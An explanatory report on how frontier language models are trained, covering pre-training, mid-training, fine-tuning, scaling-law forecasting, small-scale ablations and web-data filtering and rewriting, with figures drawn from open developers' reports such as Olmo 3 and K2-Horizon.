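# How frontier AI models are trained, stage by stage, and which parts of the work are being automated

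## What happens between raw text and a released model

A frontier AI model is a large neural network at or near the limit of what current methods and hardware can produce. The systems behind chatbots and coding assistants are mostly language models, which predict how a given text continues. A developer gathers a vast amount of text and code, trains a network on it for weeks or months, and then trains the result further until it answers questions, follows instructions and uses tools. The process has more stages than the two usually named, pre-training and post-training, and developers often use what they learn in late stages to revise earlier ones or to change how they build the next model.

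### The vocabulary of training

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, or a punctuation mark. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K2-Horizon is a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. All but the smallest have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, according to the developers' report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 379 billion parameters but uses only about 24 billion for any one token.

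Training begins with parameters that produce near-random guesses. The loss measures how bad each guess was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The loss on that token is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.80 the loss would be about 0.22, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. A model that gave equal probability to each of 250,624 possible tokens would have a loss of about 12.4 on every token.

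A gradient step lowers the loss slightly. The computer works out how the average loss over a batch of text would change if each parameter moved a little, then shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Each step averaged over about 8 million tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 during the first 2,000 steps, then fell gradually to about a tenth of that. At this batch size, 5.5 trillion tokens take well over 600,000 steps. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment, so that it can recover from a crash or start a different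 kind of training from that point.

Developers measure compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers that can have fractional parts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, uses the common rule of thumb that pre-training compute is about six times the number of training tokens times the number of parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this gives 6 × 5.5 trillion × 32 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only active parameters.

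### The two-stage picture

The division into pre-training and post-training took hold around 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They were built on GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 could continue a passage fluently but often ignored what a user asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a three-step remedy. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples. Next, contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

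Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired and instructed these contractors itself, but a second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The fine-tuning also took little compute. The supervised step used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning used 60, compared with 3,640 (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) for pre-training GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) interpreted this to mean that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had from pre-training, since a procedure that uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training has little room to teach new ones. This interpretation proved influential.

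Versions of this picture are still in use. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models for power networks, presents a pipeline of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference-based alignment as common to all frontier models. But pre-training and the later stages were never fully separate. Fine-tuning had made GPT-3 worse at some academic tasks, so OpenAI mixed some of the original pre-training data into the reinforcement learning stage. Ouyang and colleagues also note that developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps indefinitely, collecting new rankings of the latest model's outputs each time.

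### The fuller sequence

Since then, developers have added more training between the two old stages. In *Notes on Midtraining*, Wolfe (2026) lists three additions that now appear regularly in technical reports: continued pre-training of an existing model on a specialised subject, mid-training on a more carefully chosen mixture, and training on long documents. He adds that the line between the first two is blurry and that papers use the terms inconsistently.

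A developer typically starts with trial experiments on small models, because the main run is too expensive to repeat. The developer then prepares the data by collecting text, filtering it, removing duplicates and, increasingly, having existing models write or rewrite some of it. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, comes next and uses most of the compute. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, better mixture of data. The developer then turns this base model into an assistant or agent through supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts paired with desired answers) and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the outcome). The developer runs evaluations throughout and, before release, also tests for safety and makes the model cheaper to run.

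Two developers have documented the whole process in detail. The table compares their recipes, using figures from Ettinger and colleagues and *K2-Horizon*.

| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial experiments | Recipe worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer | Learning-rate rule fitted across model sizes; data mixture chosen by predicted full-scale scores |
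| Data preparation | 5.9-trillion-token mixture from a pool of 9 trillion | Web-heavy mixture, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens produced |
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases |
| Mid-training | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, merged; then 100 billion more for long inputs | 1.9 trillion tokens in four steps, with inputs growing from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens |
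| Fine-tuning and RL | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RL | RL on five separate specialist models, merged into one; then supervised fine-tuning |
| Release | Weights, checkpoints, data, code and logs | The same, plus compressed versions for smaller machines |

Developers can choose the order of the stages after mid-training. Olmo 3 Think follows the InstructGPT order, with demonstrations first and reinforcement learning last. The K2 developers reversed this order for their largest model. They used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then combined their parameters and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. Their smaller models needed other recipes. In the smallest, with a nominal 0.9 billion parameters, mathematics training sharply reduced the variety of the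 model's outputs, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding.

The proportions have also changed, though unevenly. The final fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, far more than the 13,000 prompts of 2022 but still only about 2% of the tokens in its pre-training. Much of the growth is in stages that the two-stage picture leaves out. Mid-training alone adds an eighth as many tokens as pre-training.

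The names developers give to training stages don't reliably show what they did. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) counts four stages of training for Solar Open 2, another open model, as pre-training. One stage uses 1 trillion tokens from a more strictly filtered part of the same corpus, and another uses 0.9 trillion tokens of longer inputs with reasoning and agent data mixed in. The K2 developers would call most of that mid-training.

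### How results travel backwards

The stages run roughly in sequence, but several kinds of output return to earlier stages or branch off from the main sequence.

Developers use evaluation results to change the training data. When the K2 developers tested their merged model, they found that it handled the formats of some unfamiliar agent software poorly, so they aimed the last round of fine-tuning at such gaps. The Olmo team used results from a later stage to help choose the data for an earlier one, judging candidate mid-training mixtures partly by how well the resulting base model responded to post-training. At the chip maker NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, because their base models' scores did not reliably predict how good the models would be after post-training. They compared mid-training recipes by giving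 each candidate a short, fixed amount of supervised fine-tuning and testing the result.

Developers also use older models to build newer ones, most visibly to generate training text. K2-Horizon's training data includes roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, nearly twice the number used in the entire pre-training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Developers can also reuse an older model's parameters. Most pre-training runs start from random numbers, but Solar Open 2 started from compatible parts of Solar Open 1.

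One base model can lead to several products. The Allen Institute made three variants from Olmo 3. Think reasons at length before it answers, Instruct answers briefly, and RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning so that researchers can study reinforcement learning on its own. Different companies may also develop products from the same model. Wolfe describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model. Cursor continued pre-training on code, trained the model on long inputs, fine-tuned it briefly and then used reinforcement learning.

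### Why stages are a poor way to sort the work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, drew up a list of over sixty AI research tasks in June 2026. It considered organising them by training stage, to show how far AI has taken over each one, but decided against it. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) gives two reasons. Many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under every stage. Others would fit under none, partly because real training is much more complicated than "pre-training + post-training".

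Monitoring a run is a good example of the problem, because the job is similar whether the run is pre-training, reinforcement learning or a large evaluation. Someone has to notice that the run is going wrong and restore it. Epoch AI therefore grouped its tasks by their place in the research cycle and put monitoring for all three kinds of run under one heading. It presents this as a first attempt and allows that dividing tasks by training stage might still be workable. The objection to using stages is about how to count labour. They are still the natural way to explain how a model is made, since each stage starts from the checkpoint that the last one left.

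### Which stage produces the ability

Researchers also disagree about where a model's abilities come from. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, a December 2025 essay by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, sorts them into rival groups. In Raffel's account, the architecture camp takes the data as given and looks for better networks and training methods. The pre-training data camp would accept a plain network as long as the text kept improving. The post-training camp believes it can turn any base model, however bad, into a good one. The engineering camp believes in scale and in getting more out of the hardware. The context engineers leave the model unchanged and work on its input.

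Raffel says that these are caricatures, and he offers no measurements. His impression is that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams that correspond to the camps, each handing its product to the next. He worries that this division, though convenient, probably slows progress because good questions that span the teams' work get neglected. One example is how to filter pre-training text to support the behaviour that post-training is supposed to bring out.

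The InstructGPT results support more than one view of which stage matters most. OpenAI's description of the process as "unlocking" abilities points to pre-training, but the same project found that human feedback improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. More recent evidence suggests that the value of a stage depends on the stages before and after it. Cursor gave three versions of a model small, medium and large amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Wolfe's account, the gains from the extra pre-training lasted through the later stages, though this is a company's result about its own product. But Singhal and colleagues warn that a very long stage of supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less able to benefit from reinforcement learning afterwards.

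It is also easy to credit an improvement to the wrong training stage. Ettinger and colleagues describe cases where the mid-training data contained the test questions. Reinforcement learning then appeared to work about as well with meaningless rewards as with real ones, presumably because it was drawing out answers the model had already seen. Researchers who do not know what data went into the earlier stages cannot rule this out.

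### What outsiders can see

Outsiders don't know how most of the leading commercial models are trained, because closed laboratories publish little about it. Most of the public technical detail comes from developers who release their models' weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Stricter criteria and newly added companies account for some of the fall, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies revealed least. The project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies, including OpenAI and Google, that scored zero for information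 about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 on the same index. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 open releases against 24 of the index's criteria on pre-training. All the releases listed the stages the model had gone through, but only two met the criterion for the compute used in the final training, and none adequately reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests. Thirty-seven met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only three met the one for its mix of subject areas and two the one for its mix of languages.

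Claims about a single training stage are also harder to test on closed models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, had to run its main tests on open checkpoints, because companies that sell access to a finished model offer no base model to compare it with. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon are unusual because outsiders can obtain their checkpoints, data and training logs, and can check much of what the developers report. Outsiders mostly have to infer how closely the closed laboratories follow the same steps. Singhal and colleagues state that frontier models now include a mid-training stage, but that little has been published about how developers build it.

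## Testing the recipe before the main run

A main training run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, so developers settle what they can beforehand. They often set the compute budget first. The developers of A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, had 1,024 NVIDIA H200 chips for about 75 days and chose a model to fit, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but training uses only part of that speed. Ettinger and colleagues report a utilization of roughly 41% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At 40%, the A.X K1 chips would deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 75 days. Developers then use much smaller runs to decide which network to train with that compute, on which data and with which settings.

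### Choosing a baseline

Most developers start from a published model that already works, called the baseline, and modify it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, built the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. It reports that Alibaba started its first Qwen models from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that Moonshot AI started Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. Marin, an open model-building project associated with Stanford University, copied the dimensions of its 8-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.1 and ran an experiment to choose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

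Developers borrow single findings too. A.X K1's successor has 64 attention heads, the parallel units that a network uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Its developers chose that number partly because of Kimi's published experiments, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A baseline saves a team from rediscovering problems that others have fixed, but its developers built it for their own purposes and hardware, so some of it is usually worth changing.

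### Ablations at small scale

Hugging Face had a strict rule against changing its baseline recipe without first testing that the change helped. These tests, called ablations, change one ingredient of the recipe and keep the rest fixed. The team's standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter network on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100 chips. When a change helped, the team added it to the baseline and tested the next one against the new version. Testing every combination would be impractical, since twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million recipes. Even without doing so, the team ran over 100 ablations for SmolLM3.

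A change can also pass if it leaves quality about the same and makes the model cheaper or more stable. In ordinary attention, the network keeps a separate record of past tokens for every attention head. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, those records would fill about 4 gigabytes at a length of 8,192 tokens. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share a record. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports an ablation in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did as well with shared records as with separate ones, and the team adopted them. People have to decide for each project how much quality to give up for a cheaper model.

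That test used the full-size network but cut the training from 11 trillion tokens to 100 billion. Even this takes too much compute for the largest models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a similar but smaller model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active. The Olmo team's small-scale experiments went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. That is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for pre-training the team's 32-billion-parameter model.

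Data ablations keep the network fixed and vary the text, sometimes with surprising results. Hugging Face reports that scientific preprints don't reliably produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though they look like ideal training material. It attributes the poor results to the preprints' narrow academic style.

### Measuring a model that is too small to pass tests

The obvious measure of an ablation is the loss, but losses are comparable only between runs that use the same text and tokenizer. Wikipedia's prose is easier to predict than the text of web pages, so a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss without necessarily being more capable.

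Benchmark scores are also a poor way to compare recipes on small models, which mostly perform at chance. On a test with four options per question, they score around 25% whatever the recipe. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the published description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that accuracy starts to rise above chance at roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Hugging Face's standard ablation used about a third of that.

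Developers therefore look at the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose a change raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.20 while a wrong option stays at 0.40. The model still fails the question, but the higher probability shows that it has improved. Ettinger and colleagues used a version of this measure for their small runs, dividing the negative logarithm of the answer's probability by the answer's length in bytes. They examined 25 small models and 70 published ones to find the scale at which each benchmark becomes informative.

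### Several sizes and a forecast

One ablation shows how a change behaves at one size. If the developer repeats it at several sizes, a trend appears, and a scaling law extends that trend to sizes nobody has trained yet. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. The developer finds E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to small runs. As *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* sets out, these runs typically need to share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in size and amount of data.

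In the same symbols, the rule of thumb for compute is C = 6ND. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameter. The Delphi model just mentioned has 6.70 billion parameters and was trained on 6.96 billion tokens, so the rule gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with a stated budget of 3 × 10²⁰.

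Here is an example with invented losses. Five noiseless runs are enough to find the five constants.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.90 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.10 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.70 |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.70 |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.80 |

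Only the model grows in the first three rows. The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.80 and the second by 0.40, which is half as much, so 10ᵃ = 2 and a is about 0.30. If the reductions keep halving, those after 1 billion parameters (0.20, 0.10 and so on) add up to 0.40, which is the size penalty at that point. The penalty at 100 million parameters is 0.80.

The second, fourth and fifth rows differ only in the amount of data. As the data increases, the loss falls by 0.60 and then by 0.30, so b is also about 0.30 and the data penalty at 10 billion tokens is 0.60. Subtracting both penalties from the second row's loss of 3.10 leaves E = 1.70. The remaining constants are A ≈ 205 and B ≈ 614.

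Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, over 400 times as much as the five runs together. Its size penalty is 0.20 and its data penalty is 0.15, so the forecast is 1.70 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 2.05.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the 1-billion-parameter run had come out at 2.72 instead of 2.70, the same steps would give a forecast of about 2.09. Developers reduce this risk by using many more runs than there are constants to fit.

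Marin has done this in public. Its Delphi series runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and the team registered a forecast for the largest run, with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens, before it had the result. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which Marin had made with 300 times less compute than the run used. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a second case, a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The team registered a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower.

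These are developers' reports about their own models, but registering a forecast in advance stops a team from choosing whichever fit happens to match the result. Both forecasts were of loss. To predict benchmark scores, Marin also has to convert the probabilities of right answers into accuracy, using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

### From Chinchilla to current practice

The formula became well known in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it to more than 400 training runs. They concluded that developers were making models too large and training them too briefly. They advised increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion as compute grows, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters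 but was trained on about a fifth of the tokens, using a similar amount of compute.

Few developers of released models now aim for that ratio. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, claims that nobody does Chinchilla-style training on web text any more. The published numbers mostly fit that claim. SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 170. Marin's largest Delphi run used 24 tokens per parameter, close to the old ratio, but Marin built the series for research.

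The main reason is the cost of serving customers. A developer pays for training once, but every token the finished model generates takes about two operations per active parameter. In the invented example, the best use of 6 × 10²² FLOP is a model of about 16 billion parameters trained on 620 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.046. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens uses the same compute and reaches 2.068. The smaller model is slightly worse but costs less than a third as much to run, so a company with many users will generally prefer it.

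Mixture-of-experts models complicate the formula because N could mean either all the parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 480 per active parameter but only about 16 per parameter overall. A law that counts only active parameters would treat A.X K1 and A.X K2 as equal in size, since both have 33 billion, although A.X K2 has 169 billion more parameters in total. Researchers have proposed separate laws for such models, as in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

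### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Forecasts assume that every run has good settings. The most sensitive setting is the learning rate, and a rate that works for a small model can make a large one unstable. Each output of a wide layer sums over many inputs, so the same small shift in every parameter moves the output further than it would in a narrow layer.

Trying many learning rates on the full-size model would cost too much. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules that lets the developer find the best base learning rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. The developer scales the starting values and learning rates of the internal layers with their width, so that one training step changes the outputs by about the same amount at any size. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a layer eight times as wide gets an eighth of the learning rate.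 *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that in its experiments the best rate was different for every width under ordinary settings, but stayed mostly stable under μP, with a slight upward drift.

Longer training also requires a correction. Marin multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, that factor is about 0.19.

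The Olmo team took a simpler route and kept most of the previous generation's settings. Its 32-billion-parameter model had twice the peak learning rate of its 7-billion-parameter model, although greater width alone would suggest a lower rate. Ettinger and colleagues call this unintuitive, but point out that the larger model also averaged each step over twice as many tokens, which partly compensates.

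### The derisking run and the decision to start

Changes that passed their tests separately can still interact badly, so before the main run a developer may train a smaller model with much of the recipe in place. The A.X K1 team used a 20-billion-parameter "dry-run" model, with 3 billion active parameters, to compare two ways of keeping the network's internal numbers in range during early training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model served as a similar test for the 32-billion-parameter version, though it was also a product in its own right.

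The table gives documented examples of each kind of test. Times that developers did not report are calculated from published training speeds.

| Test | Example | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Hugging Face, 1 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | 1.5 days on 8 chips | Keep or drop one change |
| Short run at full size | Hugging Face, 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About half a day on 192 chips (calculated) | Whether a change holds in the real network |
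| One step of a scaling series | Marin, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 1.5 days on 8 chips (calculated) | Model size, token count, expected loss |
| Derisking run | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | About 17 days on 512 chips (calculated) | Whether the recipe is ready for the large model |
| Main run, for comparison | SmolLM3, 11 trillion tokens | 30 days on 384 chips | |

People then decide whether to start the main run, based on whether the forecast is good enough to justify the cost and whether the untested parts are likely to cause trouble. The forecast remains useful after launch, because a loss that drifts away from it is an early sign of a fault.

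Teams differ in how much of the recipe they settle before the main run. Marin's approach with its 32-billion-parameter model was to start training, measure heavily and change the recipe along the way. Hugging Face prepared more thoroughly but still had to restart SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that appeared only at scale. The restart and the debugging used a sixth as many chip-hours as the main run.

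### Gains that disappear at scale

A change to the recipe can help a small model but hurt a large one. Suppose a change to the recipe in the worked example lowers the size penalty at 100 million parameters from 0.80 to 0.74, but the penalty then shrinks by a factor of only 1.85 for each tenfold increase in size, instead of 2. Both recipes have a penalty of 0.40 at 1 billion parameters, but at 10 billion the modified recipe's penalty is 0.216, compared with 0.20 for the original. A team that ran the ablation only at 100 million parameters would have chosen the worse recipe for a 10-billion-parameter model.

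*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives one explanation for why a design can help a small model but hurt a large one. Assumptions about language built into a network help a small model because it has too little capacity to learn the structure itself. But real text never fits those assumptions exactly, and a large model does better without them.

Small tests can also lead developers to reject good ideas. Hugging Face advises dropping anything that hurts at small scale and running longer tests of anything that helps. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some innovations, including the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, save more compute the larger the training run. A small test would undervalue such an idea. In Hugging Face's own example, scientific preprints did the most harm in small models, which raises the same doubt.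 The rule still makes sense for a team without the compute for large tests. Developers with more compute can check more of the doubtful cases, which is one reason why experiments take most of AI companies' compute spending.

Software faults can stay hidden in the same way. The practitioner's essay describes errors that expose the network to a faint trace of the token it is supposed to predict. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak, so its training looks normal, but a large one learns to rely on it and training collapses. The essay bases this on experience and gives no measurements. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is a documented case of a different hidden weakness. The team reused settings that had worked well at 8 billion parameters, and most of them transferred, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps. The team's fix was QK-norm, which rescales the numbers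 a network compares to determine how much weight to give each earlier token.

### Chance results and leaked tests

Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they begin from different random parameters or read the data in a different order. Developers can measure this variation by repeating a run with several random seeds, as Marin did for the larger Delphi sizes. Many comparisons skip this because it multiplies the compute required. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) compares training algorithms on networks of up to about 1 billion parameters using one run per configuration, so a small difference between two configurations could be due to chance.

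Benchmarks also add noise. To save time, Hugging Face scored its small models on 1,000 questions from most tests. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points if they are independent. A two-point gain is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, though comparing the models question by question reduces the error somewhat. Hugging Face dropped one benchmark as too noisy, and the Olmo team either removed several noisy benchmarks or added questions to them. Running many ablations also produces false positives. If 100 changes all had no effect, about five would still pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

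Contamination is harder to spot, because more runs do not average it away. If one of two candidate data mixtures happens to contain the test questions, its model scores higher and the developer chooses it for the wrong reason. The Olmo team searched its data for test material and kept four benchmarks aside, running none of them on Olmo 3 before release. On the programming tests used during development, the 32-billion-parameter base model averaged 8.6 points below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size and 1.9 points below Google's Gemma 3. On the programming test kept aside, it scored 18.5 points below Qwen but 4.1 above Gemma. The wider gap with Qwen could mean that the team had tuned its recipe to the tests it could see, but the gain against Gemma does not fit that explanation. Neither Alibaba nor Google has published the training data for those models, so leaked questions in that data could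 also explain part of the difference.

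## Pre-training: preparing the data and keeping the run alive

Once a developer has settled on a recipe, engineers have to turn raw web pages into trillions of tokens of usable text, then keep the training run going until it produces a base model. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's share of Olmo 3's compute at over 90%, so mistakes at this stage are expensive.

### From web pages to a pool of text

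Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and stripped out the page code to leave plain text. The team then used simple rules to remove most of the documents, dropping pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages not in English.

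The team then removed duplicates, which arise because crawlers revisit the same sites. Identical documents are easy to find by computing a short code from each text and comparing the codes. To find near-copies, the team used MinHash, which reduces each document to a small set of fingerprints. Documents that share many fingerprints probably share most of their text. Finally, the team cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and footers, but kept at least one copy of each.

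| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion, with 14% less text |

About 4% of the documents remained. The team processed academic PDFs separately and used two of Google's Gemma models to find files that exposed personal information, such as bank statements. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs checked.

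### Filtering by quality and setting the proportions

The surviving pages still vary widely in quality, so developers rate them with a classifier, usually a small, fast program that scores a document by the words it contains. They train it on examples of good text and of ordinary web text. People choose these examples and so decide what counts as quality. Most of the Olmo team's good examples were answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, so a high score from its classifier means that a page resembles those.

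The simplest way to use the scores is to keep only the pages above a cut-off. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text for OLMo 2 came from a collection that kept the top 10% of pages. For Olmo 3, the team instead varied how often each page appeared. In one example, it discarded the bottom 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. Ettinger and colleagues report that when they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, repeating the best pages worked better than taking the top quarter once.

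The team also had to decide how much text to take from each subject. It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each, using a different mixture for every model. It then fitted a formula for each test to predict the score from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The rule of thumb was five models per subject. For the 24 web subjects, that means about 120 models and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the 32-billion-parameter pre-training run.

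The chosen mixture had far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a check on 1-billion-parameter models, it lowered the error on the right answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte compared with the natural proportions. For a 20-byte answer, that slightly more than doubles the probability the model gives it. Results got worse on 13 of the 54 tests, though by no more than 0.035 bits per byte. However, the team ran the search on an older web collection because its own was not ready, and assumed that the preferred proportions would carry over. The best mixture also depends on the goal, since searches that favoured mathematics, coding or question answering each produced a different one.

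Developers also search the training data for benchmark questions, a step called decontamination. A program looks for passages that also appear in the tests. The Olmo team built a new tool for this and applied it in the last of five rounds of trials for its mid-training mixture. The team also refiltered a mathematics dataset it had used for OLMo 2. Text matching can miss translated or reworded questions.

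### Rewriting web text with a model

Good pages are scarce. Olmo 3's mixture contains its mathematical web pages about four and a half times over, and repeating a text more than a handful of times adds little. Many developers therefore have an existing model rewrite pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common forms of rewriting. The model either turns a page into clear, well-organised English in the style of Wikipedia or recasts its information as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model does not have to supply them.

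Synthetic text is now produced at the scale of pre-training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages.

Rewriting text for pre-training apparently does not require a strong model, which makes it much cheaper to rewrite trillions of tokens. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI had four models rewrite the same kind of text. For each, it trained a new model on 10 billion tokens of the rewritten text mixed with 10 billion tokens of web text. All four new models scored substantially higher than a web-text baseline, which scored 45.5%. Three of the scores were nearly identical, and the best data came from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A model's own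 test scores did not predict how well it rewrote. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it has an interest in these results.

Other researchers have measured which parts of the process help. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports an ablation on 400-million-parameter models that removed one kind of rewriting at a time. Removing reformatting, which puts facts into a more structured form, lowered scores by 4.6% on world knowledge and 2.6% on common-sense reasoning. Removing rephrasing lowered scores by 4.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. *RePro* (2025) reports that 77.2% of the gain remained when the rewriting model worked only on pages outside the high-quality set. Much of the benefit therefore came from salvaging text that a filter would have discarded.

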